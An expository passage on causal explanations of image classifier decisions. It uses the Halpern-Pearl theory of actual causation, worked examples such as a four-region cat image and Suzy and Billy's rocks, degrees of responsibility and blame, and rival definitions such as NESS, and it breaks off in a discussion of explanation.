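# Causal explanations of classifier decisions and the theory of actual causation behind them

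## What does a causal explanation of a classifier's decision say?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input one label from a fixed list. An image classifier takes the color values of an image's pixels and returns a word such as "ladybug" or "bus". Other classifiers sort loan applications, emails or medical records. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for every label and return the label with the highest score. That score, usually scaled between 0 and 1, is the classifier's confidence in the label. A causal explanation of a decision identifies parts of the input that caused the label, meaning parts whose presence is enough to produce it or whose removal changes it. The definitions behind such explanations come from the theory of actual causation, the study of what caused a particular event, which computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl have developed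 since 2001.

People want explanations of neural networks' decisions because an algorithm sets a network's coefficients during training, and it is hard to trace afterwards how the layers turn pixel values into a label. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) expect a good explanation to show the user why the network gave a particular input its label. A doctor who receives the output "tumor" for a brain scan may want to know which part of the scan produced it. If it was a patch outside the skull, something is probably wrong with the classifier.

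Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, call an explanation method white-box if it needs free access to the network's layers, and grey-box if it needs some extra information such as the gradient, the rate at which a score changes as a pixel changes. A black-box method only submits inputs and reads the outputs. Many medical systems are proprietary and allow only black-box access, and some return just the winning label without its confidence. Causal explanations suit such systems because they are defined only in terms of inputs and outputs.

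They are also local, meaning that each one explains the decision on a single input, for instance one photograph labeled "ladybug". A global explanation covers everything the classifier labels that way. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) is closer to global. It looks for a set of possible inputs, which it calls a region, such that belonging to the region coincides, with high probability, with receiving an output in a certain range. In the explanation of a single decision, a region is instead a set of features within one input. For an image, these features are pixels, and they need not be connected.

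### Heat maps and sets of pixels

Most tools for explaining image classifiers produce a heat map. They score each pixel by its importance to the label and show higher scores in hotter colors. The meaning of the score depends on the tool. LIME, one of the best-known, fits a simple model, usually linear, to the classifier's behavior on inputs close to the original, and its heat map shows that model's weights. RISE covers random parts of the image many times and scores each pixel by the classifier's average output when that pixel is visible. Chockler and colleagues point out that the two maps are not directly comparable because the tools have no common definition of an explanation.

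A causal explanation is a set of pixels, and anyone who can run the classifier can check it. For one photograph of a ladybug, Chockler and colleagues' tool, ReX, found a set covering less than 1% of the image. Checking this explanation means keeping those pixels, masking all the others (replacing their values with a chosen substitute, such as zero), and running the classifier again to see whether it still outputs "ladybug". A heat map cannot be checked this way as it stands, because it does not specify how many of the hot pixels belong to the explanation.

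The contrast is less sharp in practice. Anyone can turn a heat map into a set of pixels by adding pixels in order of rank until the classifier gives the original label again, and Chockler and colleagues did this with the output of every tool they compared. ReX also ranks the pixels first, but it uses the ranking only to search for a set. That set is the explanation, and ReX tests whether it is enough to produce the label by using the classifier itself rather than a simplified model of it.

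### Two tests

There are two natural ways to test a region of an image. The first is to mask everything outside the region. If the label stays the same, the region is sufficient for that label. The second is to mask only the region. If the label changes, the decision depended on something in that region. The whole image trivially passes both tests (provided a blank image gets a different label), so the interesting regions are the minimal ones, which would fail the test if any pixel were removed from them.

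The pair is older than its causal formulation. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, described a "deletion game" and a "preservation game". They worked with degrees of success. In one experiment they looked for the smallest box that, once blurred, would suppress the original label's score by 80, 90, 95 or 99%. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, described the smallest sufficient region and the smallest destroying region, and their photograph of several seals shows how much the two can differ. Parts of a single seal's face, whiskers included, were enough for the classifier to return "seal" with over 90% confidence. To lose the label, they had to remove a much larger region containing nearly all the evidence of seals, because masking one seal leaves the others in view.

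A region can keep the original label even when the classifier has little confidence in it. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, report an image that a standard network labeled "wash basin" with confidence 0.6. A very small region, revealed alone, received the same label with confidence 0.04, which was enough only because every other label scored lower. The plain form of the test doesn't set a minimum confidence, but one can be added.

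Both tests also need values to replace the removed pixels. Earlier work chose these by rule of thumb, such as the mean of each color channel, according to *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018), which instead draws plausible replacements from a model that generates images. The classifier may respond differently to a gray patch than to a plausible stretch of lawn, so each test's result is relative to the replacement used.

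### Variables, equations and interventions

Masking part of an image and running the classifier again is a small experiment, and the theory of actual causation has a notation for such experiments. Its basic object is the causal model, a set of variables together with equations that fix the value of each variable from the values of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the idea with a gas grill, whose workings come down to three equations:

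- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob, gas level and flame level each range from 0 (off) to 3 (high). Meat cooked ranges from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). The remaining variables are 1 for yes and 0 for no.

Gas level, Flame and Meat cooked are endogenous variables, which means the equations determine their values. The exogenous variables get their values from outside the model. They represent whether the gas is connected, where the knob is set, whether someone presses the igniter and whether there is meat on the grill. A context is a setting of all the exogenous variables. For example, if the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, someone presses the igniter and the meat is on the grill, the equations give a gas level of 3, a flame of 3 and well-done meat. If the equations contain no loops, a context determines the values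 of all the endogenous variables.

An intervention deletes the equation for a variable, sets that variable to a chosen value and leaves every other equation alone. Suppose that in the context just described someone forces the flame down to 1. The meat now comes out rare, because its equation still takes the flame as input. The gas level stays at 3, because its equation doesn't include the flame. Changes run only from causes to effects. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* therefore compares the equals sign to an assignment in a programming language. The right-hand side determines the left-hand side, so forcing a value on the left doesn't change the right.

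In symbols, a causal model M consists of a signature S, which lists the exogenous variables U, the endogenous variables V and the possible values of each, and a collection F of equations, one for every endogenous variable. Writing u for a context, the expression

(M, u) ⊨ [Y ← y] φ

means that in model M and context u, the statement φ is true once an intervention has set Y to y. For the grill, (M, u) ⊨ [Flame ← 1](Meat cooked = 1).

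The modeler chooses the variables, and Halpern and Pearl stress that one event may count as a cause of another in one model but not in a closely related one. They see this as an advantage because it shifts the dispute to which model better represents the situation. The definition relies on equations that already encode causal relationships, which may seem circular, but Halpern and Pearl do not aim to reduce causation to something non-causal. The equations express general knowledge, such as that lightning can start forest fires, and the definition uses this knowledge to determine what caused a particular fire.

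### The cause of one event

That reply relies on an old distinction between type causality, which concerns general claims, and actual causality, which concerns particular events. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, illustrates it with the general claim that smoking causes lung cancer and the particular claim that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused his cancer last year. The general claim can be true while the particular one is false, since a smoker may get cancer for some other reason.

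Courts have to deal with both general and specific causal claims. In *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, Dawid and Musio (2021) discuss a 2014 lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Lipitor, a drug made by Pfizer, had given them diabetes. The plaintiffs had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it had caused diabetes in the individual women. The court found the general claim unproven for doses of 10, 20 and 40 mg but open to consideration at 80 mg. It found the specific claim unproven in the two cases selected for closer attention. Dawid and Musio observe that the specific question is odd for a statistician, because there is no unknown event to estimate. Everyone agrees that the woman took the drug and developed diabetes. The only doubt is whether the drug caused the diabetes, and nobody can observe what would have happened if she hadn't taken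 it.

One can run the same image through a classifier a second time with a region masked by substitute values. If the network always gives the same output for the same input, the second run shows what the label would have been with those values in place. Defining causation remains difficult, because a region can contribute to a label even though masking it changes nothing, if another region would have produced the label anyway. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) notes that a universal mathematical definition of actual causation has proved hard to find, that some philosophers have stopped looking for one, and that Halpern and Pearl's definitions remain the most influential.

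### A classifier with four regions

A toy case small enough to work through by hand has both difficulties and structure. An image shows a cat on a lawn and divides into four regions: the ears E, the whiskers W, the tail T and the grass G. Each region is either visible (1) or masked (0). The classifier returns "cat" when T is visible, and also when E and W are both visible; otherwise it returns "not cat", as it does for a blank image. If O = 1 stands for the output "cat", the whole classifier comes down to one equation:

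O = T or (E and W)

G does not appear in it, so eight combinations cover every case.

| Visible among E, W and T | Label |
|---|---|
| none | not cat |
| E | not cat |
| W | not cat |
| T | cat |
| E, W | cat |
| E, T | cat |
| W, T | cat |
| E, W, T | cat |

We can find the sufficient regions by starting from the blank image and revealing as little as possible. Revealing the tail alone restores the label "cat". Revealing only the ears or only the whiskers does not, but revealing both does. So {T} and {E, W} are each sufficient, and neither contains an unnecessary part. {E, T} also yields the label, but the ears are unnecessary because the tail is enough.

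The other test masks regions of the full image. With the tail masked, the ears and whiskers are still enough for the label "cat". With the ears masked, or both the ears and whiskers, the tail is still enough. Masking any single region leaves the label unchanged. Masking {E, T} changes it, since whiskers and grass are not enough, and so does masking {W, T}. In the notation of causal models, where u is the context in which all four regions are visible, the result for {E, T} is written (M, u) ⊨ [E ← 0, T ← 0](O = 0). The tail is therefore sufficient for the label "cat" but not necessary.

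Real images can also have several separate explanations. Chockler and Halpern describe a picture of a cat whose label a tool might explain by the ears and nose, by the tail and hind paws, or by the front paws and fur. They regard each as an acceptable explanation of why the image received its label.

The toy case also shows what information a heat map can lose. SHAP, a widely used family of tools, estimates Shapley values, which measure how much each feature contributes to an outcome. One way to compute them is to reveal the regions one by one in every possible order and, each time, credit the region that turns the label into "cat". The grass never changes the label, so only the six orders of E, W and T matter. T gets the credit in four of them, E in one and W in one. Now take a different classifier, which returns "cat" when T is visible together with at least one of E and W. The counts are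 again four for T and one each for E and W. The two classifiers therefore have identical heat maps, even though in the second the tail no longer suffices by itself, and masking the tail alone is enough to lose the label.

A causal explanation describes the classifier, not what makes an animal a cat. {T} suffices because the classifier would return "cat" for a tail alone, though a cat that has lost its tail is still a cat. If the equation had been O = G, the grass would have been the correct explanation of the label "cat". Chockler and colleagues insist that image classifiers operate on data, "not over what the image represents". Masking the pixels of a tail changes some numbers in a file and leaves the ears unchanged. Kelly and Chockler do not claim that causal explanations are easier for people to interpret than other kinds, because training does not require a network to use cues that people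 would recognize.

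## When is one event an actual cause of another?

The simplest definition of causation is the but-for test: one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. In the toy image, revealing the tail alone is enough to produce the label "cat", but masking it leaves the label unchanged, so by this test the tail did not cause the label. David Hume stated the idea in 1748, writing that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed", and the philosopher David Lewis built an influential theory on it in 1973. Halpern and Hitchcock note in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) that the but-for test may also be the one courts use most often in injury cases.

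In the notation of causal models, X = x is a but-for cause of φ if both are true in (M, u) and there is another value x′ for which

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′] ¬φ

where ¬φ means that φ is false.

The but-for test goes wrong when an outcome has a backup cause. Halpern and Pearl describe two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest. Let A1 = 1 and A2 = 1 stand for the two dropped matches. If it takes both matches to burn the forest down, the equation is Fire = A1 and A2, and each match is a but-for cause. If one match is enough, the equation is Fire = A1 or A2, and the forest would still have burned down if only one arsonist had dropped a match. Neither match is then a but-for cause, so the fire seems to have no cause. This situation is called overdetermination.

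Preemption is a harder problem. In a story by the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if hers had not. Nearly everyone says that Suzy's throw broke the bottle and Billy's did not, yet neither throw passes the but-for test.

Lewis tried to handle backup causes by proposing that C causes E if a chain of events connects them and each event would not have happened without the one before. This works for some cases of preemption. Suppose a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee loses nerve. Once the trainee fires, the supervisor does nothing, so the death depends on the bullet and the bullet depends on the trainee. The account fails when Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first. Billy's rock is already in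 the air, so the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy's had missed, and no unbroken chain of dependence connects her throw to the shattering.

### The 2015 definition

Halpern and Pearl's solution is to keep the but-for test but apply it with parts of the situation held fixed. They published a definition in 2001 and a corrected one in 2005, and in 2015 Halpern proposed a simpler version. In that version, a set of events X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if it meets three conditions:

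- **AC1.** X = x and φ are both true in (M, u).
- **AC2.** There are other values x′ for X, and a (possibly empty) set W of other variables with actual values w, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 limits causes to events that happened. AC2 is the but-for test, except that when we change X, we may hold some of the variables that depend on it at their actual values. A contingency is a choice of which variables, W, to hold. If W is empty, AC2 is the plain but-for test, so any but-for cause that is a single event is also an actual cause. AC3 removes irrelevant details. Without it, dropping a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire whenever dropping the match was a cause.

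In the arsonist example, if the fire needs both matches, each match is a cause by itself, and the pair is not a cause because it isn't minimal. If one match is enough, changing A1 to 0 does not prevent the fire, whether or not we hold A2 at 1, but changing both to 0 does. The cause is therefore the pair {A1 = 1, A2 = 1}, and each match is only part of it.

This sounds odd, since most people would call each arsonist a cause. In *Actual Causality*, Halpern offers two ways to make sense of it. What people ordinarily call a cause may correspond to part of a cause in the technical sense. Alternatively, we can treat the fact that at least one arsonist dropped a match as a but-for cause. The 2015 definition also has the advantage of distinguishing a fire that needed both matches from one that needed only one. Under the earlier versions, each match was a cause by itself in both cases.

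### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

The simplest model of the rock-throwing story has three variables: ST for Suzy's throw, BT for Billy's throw and BS for the bottle shattering. The equation is BS = ST ∨ BT, where ∨ means "or". This is the arsonists' equation under different names, so the two throws come out as equal parts of one cause. The model leaves out the reason for blaming Suzy, which is that her rock hit the bottle and Billy's did not. Halpern and Pearl therefore add a variable for each hit:

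- SH = ST
- BH = BT ∧ ¬SH
- BS = SH ∨ BH

The symbol ∧ means "and". According to the second equation, Billy's rock hits the intact bottle if he throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit it. The table shows what happened when both threw, followed by three interventions.

| | ST | SH | BT | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ST ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ST ← 0, with BH held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
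| BT ← 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suzy's throw is an actual cause of the bottle shattering. If she doesn't throw, Billy's rock hits and the bottle shatters anyway. But Billy's rock didn't actually hit (BH = 0), so AC2 lets us hold BH at 0, and then nothing hits the bottle and it stays whole. Billy's throw is not a cause, because without it Suzy's rock still shatters the bottle, and holding other variables at their actual values cannot stop her rock from hitting. His throw is not part of a larger cause either, because any set of earlier events whose change saves the bottle must include ST or SH, and each of those is a cause by itself.

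One might object that the new variables assume the answer. Halpern and Pearl respond with a second model in which, for each moment, one variable records whether a rock hits the bottle and another whether the bottle is already in pieces. No variable records whose rock it was, but Suzy's is still the only throw that counts as a cause. Halpern and Pearl concede that a model needs some variable whose value depends on which throw broke the bottle. Lawyers need the same sort of evidence to show that one gunman rather than another killed someone, such as the side on which the bullet entered.

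### Why Halpern changed the definition

The 2001 and 2005 versions allowed contingencies that never happened. To show that the first arsonist caused the fire, one could imagine that the second dropped no match. The fire then depends on the first match alone. The same reasoning applies to the second match, so each match is a cause by itself.

This freedom needs a restriction, because one could also suppose that Suzy did not throw, and then whether the bottle shatters depends on Billy's throw. The 2001 definition therefore included a second part in AC2. With the candidate cause at its actual value and the contingency in place, the outcome must still occur when any of the remaining variables are reset to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this requirement because if Suzy doesn't throw and BH is reset to 0, the bottle stays whole even though Billy throws.

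In 2003, Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case that the restriction doesn't handle. A prisoner will die if B fires a gun that A has loaded, or if C loads and fires a different gun: D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C. In fact A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. A's act should not be a cause of the death, since nobody fired the gun A loaded. But in the contingency where B shoots and C does not, the prisoner dies if and only if A loaded the gun, so the 2001 version makes A's act a cause. The 2005 version requires that the outcome still occur when A loads the gun and only part of the contingency is in place. If C doesn't shoot and B still doesn't either, the prisoner lives, so A's act is no longer a cause.

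In a later counterexample, Brad Weslake described a lamp with three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, that lights up when at least two switches are in the same position. The first switch is at 1 and the other two are at −1, so the lamp is on. The first switch matches neither of the others and seems to have nothing to do with the lamp being on. But the 2005 version counts its position as a cause, because in the contingency where the second switch is at 1, moving the first to 0 turns the lamp off. Jonathan Livengood found a similar problem in elections. If A beats B by 17 votes to 2, B's two voters are not causes of A's victory. If there is also a third candidate who receives no votes, the earlier versions count B's voters as causes, because one can imagine eight of A's supporters switching to the third candidate.

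Halpern's remedy, in the 2015 version, was to let us hold variables only at their actual values, since people who argue that Suzy broke the bottle point to what actually happened. This restriction rules out the gun that nobody fired, the mismatched switch and B's two voters. It also makes the second half of AC2 unnecessary, because holding variables at their actual values while the candidate cause keeps its own cannot change the outcome. The 2015 version is easier to compute and strictly more demanding than the earlier two. Halpern proved that any part of a cause under it is a cause by itself under both earlier versions, and the lamp shows that the reverse does not hold.

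### The causes of the label "cat"

In the toy image, where O = T ∨ (E ∧ W), masking any one region does not change the label "cat", so no single region is an actual cause. Masking {E, T} or {W, T} does change the label, and every other set that changes it contains one of these pairs. The actual causes of "cat" are therefore {E = 1, T = 1} and {W = 1, T = 1}.

The tail, the ears and the whiskers are each part of a cause of the label, and in everyday speech we could call any of them a cause. The grass is not part of any cause. So the tail helped cause the label, which the but-for test on single regions could not show.

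Contingencies don't affect this result. Masking the tail has no effect on the ears, so holding the ears at their actual value changes nothing. In Chockler and Halpern's terms, the regions are causally independent, meaning that setting some of them has no effect on the others. For a model like this, AC2 is equivalent to the but-for test applied to sets of regions.

This result applies to one context only. If the ears were already masked in the original image, the label would still be "cat", but only because of the tail. {T = 1} would then be the only cause, so the whiskers would no longer be part of a cause.

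### Responsibility and blame

Actual causation is all-or-nothing, but being one of many contributors seems different from being decisive. Twenty years before their paper on image classifiers, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, defined a degree of responsibility to capture this. If X = x is not a cause of φ, its degree is 0. Otherwise it is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change from their actual values before φ depends on X.

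Suppose a candidate wins a vote 6–5. Each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so k = 0 and each has degree of responsibility 1. If the vote is 11–0, five others must switch sides before any one vote becomes decisive, so k = 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. If the vote is 1001–0, each voter's degree is 1/501. People who voted for the loser have degree 0.

Halpern's *Actual Causality* adapts the score to the 2015 version, making it 1/k, where k is the smallest possible total of events in the cause and variables held fixed in the contingency. The voters' scores stay the same, since any six votes form a cause of an 11–0 victory. Suzy's score in the model with SH and BH falls from 1 to 1/2. The contingency holds BH at its actual value, 0, which the 2004 count ignores because nothing has changed, but the newer count includes every held variable. Chockler and Halpern had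 already noted another way to reach 1/2. If one considers it unreasonable to suppose that Billy's accurate throw misses, then Billy must not throw at all, which is one change.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that degrees of responsibility do not behave like probabilities. The eleven voters' degrees, for example, add up to 11/6 rather than 1. Degrees of responsibility also differ from Shapley values. In the toy image, the tail's Shapley value is four times that of the ears, but the tail, ears and whiskers each have degree of responsibility 1/2, because masking one other region is enough to make any of them decisive. A region's degree of responsibility depends only on the smallest number of other regions that must be masked to make it decisive.

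In voting experiments that Halpern describes, the degree of responsibility predicted people's judgments of responsibility in many situations, but only qualitatively. Those judgments also depended on what was normal and on how likely the events were beforehand.

Blame adds the question of what someone knew. Responsibility assumes that all the facts are available, including how the world works. The degree of blame is the expected degree of responsibility, averaged over the situations (M, u) that the person considered possible before acting:

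degree of blame = Σ Pr(M, u) × degree of responsibility in (M, u) once the act is done

In a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen, only one rifle has live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has degree of blame 1/10, which is his average degree of responsibility over the ten possibilities. The average can also be taken over different models. If Suzy thinks it equally likely that the bottle is already broken, that the two rocks will hit together, that hers will hit first, or that Billy won't throw, her degrees of responsibility by the 2004 count are 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, so her degree of blame is 5/8.

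A doctor whose drug kills a patient with high blood pressure may have degree of responsibility 1. If the doctor had no idea that the drug was dangerous for such patients, the degree of blame is 0. A lawyer could reply that the doctor should have known, which means averaging responsibility over the beliefs the doctor should have had. Neither score determines whether an act was morally wrong, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out the person's intentions and alternatives.

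Halpern thinks some disputes about causes are better treated as disputes about blame. In one example, company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kg to kill them, each company is a but-for cause. If it takes 50 kg, the two together are the cause. If it takes 80 kg, only company A is a cause under the 2015 version, although the law would typically hold B partly responsible too. Under the earlier versions, B's status depends on whether A could have dumped some intermediate amount, such as 50 kg, which seems irrelevant to what B did. Halpern suggests that B can still deserve some blame, since it may not have known how much A would dump.

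### The choice of variables

Adding SH and BH changed the verdict on Billy, and critics see this sensitivity to the choice of variables as a weakness. It can matter in practice, for example in a loan decision. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) imagine a bank that checks the credit scores of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. Changing only her gender would not have helped, because a man with her score would fail the check. Changing only her score would not have helped either, because the bank never looked at it.

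Let Male and Good stand for the applicant's gender and credit, and let Failed = 1 if the applicant fails a credit check. The bank's procedure is then

- Failed = Male ∧ ¬Good
- Loan = Male ∧ ¬Failed

For Alice, all four variables are 0. She never failed a check, so we may hold Failed at 0 while changing Male to 1, and she then gets the loan. Her gender is therefore an actual cause of the rejection and her credit is not part of any cause, which agrees with most people's judgment. If we leave out Failed and write the policy as Loan = Male ∧ Good, every applicant still gets the same decision, but changing Male or Good alone would not get Alice the loan. The cause is now her gender and credit together. Someone who can only submit applications and read the decisions cannot tell the two models apart.

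Halpern defends this dependence with a fire that has two sufficient sources, lightning (L) and a match (MD). He adds variables for whether the fire came about through lightning only, the match only, or both. The first two are 0 because both sources were present. If we hold them at 0, removing either the lightning or the match prevents the fire, so each becomes a cause by itself. If the model instead has only one extra variable, B = ¬L ∧ MD, and the fire's equation is L ∨ B, lightning is the sole cause and the match is not even part of a cause. Halpern thinks that including a variable shows an interest in that detail. On this view, the model without extra variables suits someone who only cares whether there was a fire, but not someone who cares whether lightning was involved.

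Halpern and Pearl make the same point with a railway switch. An engineer flips the switch, so a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks meet again further on. If one variable records which track the train took, flipping the switch is not a cause of its arrival. If the model has separate variables for "took the left track" and "took the right track", flipping the switch is a cause, because we can hold the left-track variable at 0 while undoing the flip, and then the train does not arrive. In their view, the second model describes a different situation, in which a track might fail.

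These replies show that the verdicts follow systematically from the model. They don't establish which model to use, and in Alice's case that choice determines whether the bank rejected her because of her gender alone.

### Same equations, different verdicts

Even with the variables settled, the equations may not be enough to identify the causes. Christopher Hitchcock tells of an assassin who has poison but decides at the last minute not to use it. A bodyguard, unaware of this, puts an antidote in the victim's coffee, and the victim survives. Let N = 1 if the assassin uses no poison and B = 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote. Then Survives = N ∨ B, the same equation as for the fire that needed only one match. Both matches seem to have caused the fire, but few people would say that the antidote saved a victim whom nobody had poisoned. Any definition based only on the equations has to treat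 the two cases alike. Under the 2015 version, the antidote and the arsonist's match are each part of a cause rather than a cause.

A case of preemption can also have equations of the same form as a case that people judge differently. Suppose two bodyguards want to look like heroes. The first puts an antidote in the victim's drink, and the second adds poison only once the antidote is there to neutralize it. If we hold the poison in place and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote is an actual cause of survival under all three versions. Most people disagree, since without the antidote there would have been no poison. The equations have the same form as those for an assassin with a backup, where the corresponding verdict is right.

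Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, called this a serious defect and repaired it by adding information about what is normal. Halpern and Hitchcock developed the idea by ranking worlds, where a world is an assignment of values to all the endogenous variables. They write s ⪰ s′ if s is at least as normal as s′, and they allow some pairs of worlds to be incomparable. AC2 then also requires the world that results from changing X and fixing W to be at least as normal as the actual one. A forest without lightning or arson is more normal than one with both, so the fire's causes still count as causes. A world where the assassin poisons the coffee and the bodyguard adds no antidote is arguably not comparable with the actual one, so the antidote no longer counts as a cause. In the case of the two bodyguards, the second one adds poison without an antidote in the required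 world, contrary to their plan, so the new condition excludes that world as abnormal.

Ranking worlds by normality also lets us grade causes as better or worse. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk that administrative assistants may take but professors may not. An assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later there is none left for an important message. Both acts are but-for causes of the problem, yet most people name the professor as the cause. A world in which the professor follows the rule is more normal than one in which the assistant goes without a pen, so the professor's act is the better cause.

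One objection is that causation is supposed to be objective, while norms differ between people and often involve values. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that once the variables are chosen, the equations are objective and experiments could test them. Deciding which event was "the" cause comes afterwards and often serves to assign responsibility, so they see no reason to expect it to be free of norms. They also think a theory should represent disagreement. Suppose a neighbor fails to water someone's flowers during a hot spell and the flowers die. Some philosophers deny that an omission can be a cause, some accept it, and others say that it depends on whether the neighbor was supposed to water them. All of them can agree on the equations and differ only in the ranking. People can therefore disagree about a causal claim because they use different variables or different rankings, and the theory doesn't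 supply either.

Urbaniak and colleagues object that AC2 is satisfied if any contingency, however far-fetched, reveals a dependence. Someone who drops a match beside a fuel pump counts as a cause of the resulting fire, but so does someone who drops a match two hundred feet away, where it lights the tail of a passing squirrel that then runs to the gas station. Urbaniak and colleagues therefore grade causes with a score that averages over many contingencies, weighted by plausibility, instead of using only the single best one. Under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the event is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. Because they estimate the average by sampling, they can miss a dependence that appears only under a rare contingency.

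### Rival definitions

Like Halpern and Pearl, the philosophers Hitchcock, James Woodward and Hall define actual causation by first modifying the model in some permissible way and then applying the but-for test. They disagree about which modifications are permissible, and small differences matter.

Under Hitchcock's 2001 account, we test one causal path at a time and hold everything off the path at its actual value. This resembles the 2015 version, but it fails when a cause works through two paths. Suppose A sets both B and C, and D = B ∨ C. Without A there is no D, so A is a cause. But when we test the path through B, we must hold C at 1, so D occurs even without A. The path through C has the same problem. The 2015 version avoids this problem because it lets us hold no variables fixed.

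Hall considers an account that permits changes to variables off the path only if every variable on the path keeps its actual value. In Halpern's counterexample, two people vote on a measure that passes if at least one of them votes for it, and a machine counts the votes. Both vote in favor. To test whether the first vote is a cause, we would have to remove the second, but that changes the machine's total from 2 to 1. The total is on the path, so the account doesn't permit the change. The same is true for the second vote, so the account implies that neither vote caused the measure to pass, though each would count as a cause without the machine.

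Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, objects to adjusting a definition to fit a potentially endless supply of examples and prefers to start from principles. His definition builds on the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed in 1985. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together enough for the outcome, and the set would not have been enough without it.

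Beckers states the NESS test in structural equations. C = c is a direct NESS cause of E = e if C = c, together with some (possibly empty) set of other actual events W = w, guarantees E = e through E's own equation whatever values the remaining variables take, and W = w alone does not. Any other NESS cause is connected to its effect by a chain of direct NESS causes. When one match is enough to start the fire, each arsonist's match passes the test because it guarantees the fire by itself. A chain of direct causes connects Suzy's throw to the shattered bottle, since her throw guarantees her hit and her hit guarantees that the bottle shatters. Billy's throw leads to no hit, so no such chain connects it to the shattered bottle. The test requires no contingencies and doesn't depend on what would have happened otherwise.

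Halpern's 2008 paper already contained a definition based on NESS and gave conditions under which it agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition. Beckers does not accept it as a version of Wright's test. If the trainee assassin loses nerve and the supervisor shoots, the victim would have lived if the supervisor had not shot, but the NESS-based definition does not count the shot as a cause.

Causation is not transitive under the Halpern-Pearl definition, which Halpern and Pearl illustrate with another story by Hall. Billy is ill. One dose of a medicine cures him and two doses kill him. Monday's doctor treats him, so Tuesday's doctor does not. Monday's treatment causes Tuesday's doctor to hold back, and the absence of a second dose keeps Billy alive. If causation were transitive, Monday's treatment would therefore be a cause of his being alive. But without it he would have received his one dose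 on Tuesday and lived, and the definition does not count it as an actual cause.

Beckers deals with such cases by adding a counterfactual condition to NESS, which requires that some other value of C would not have produced the same outcome along the same path or any part of it. Monday's treatment fails this condition because skipping it would also have kept Billy from a double dose, without the step through Tuesday's doctor. Suzy's throw meets the condition because, if she had not thrown, the bottle would have shattered by a different route, through Billy's hit.

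On the toy image, NESS picks out the same regions as the 2015 definition. The tail is a cause because it is sufficient by itself, the ears and whiskers are causes because each is a necessary element of the sufficient set {E, W}, and the grass is not a cause. The two definitions group the regions differently. NESS uses the sets {T} and {E, W}, either of which guarantees the label when present. The actual causes under the 2015 definition are {E, T} and {W, T}, and masking either one removes the label.

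## What turns a cause into an explanation?

In the toy image, the ears and the tail together are an actual cause of the label "cat", because masking both removes it. But an explanation of the label doesn't need to mention the ears, since the tail alone would have produced it. Other causes leave out too much. If a fire needs matches from two arsonists, each match is a cause, but someone told about only one arsonist will want to know who the other was. Other causes don't help because the listener already knows them. A forest can't burn without oxygen, but someone asking about a forest fire already knows there was air.

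### Laws, surprise and causes

The philosopher Carl Hempel treated explanation as a kind of deduction, in which a law of nature and some particular facts together imply the fact to be explained. Halpern (2025), in *Explanations of Mathematical Statements*, gives an example that fits this account well, an explanation of why 4373 is the sum of two squares. By a theorem of Fermat's, an odd prime is the sum of two squares if and only if it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and 4373 is such a prime.

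Deduction can run in the wrong direction for an explanation. Given the position of the sun, we can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow's length, but only the height explains the shadow. Halpern and Pearl raise the same objection to Wesley Salmon's statistical model of explanation, because probabilistic dependence has no direction either.

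Peter Gärdenfors argued that what explains a fact depends on what the listener already knows. In his view, a fact needs explaining when it is surprising, and an explanation is information that would have made it less surprising. One of his examples is a Mr. Johansson, who has lung cancer after working for years in asbestos manufacturing. His job explains the illness to someone who didn't know where he had worked. Someone who knew about the job but not the dangers of asbestos needs to hear about the link between asbestos and cancer.

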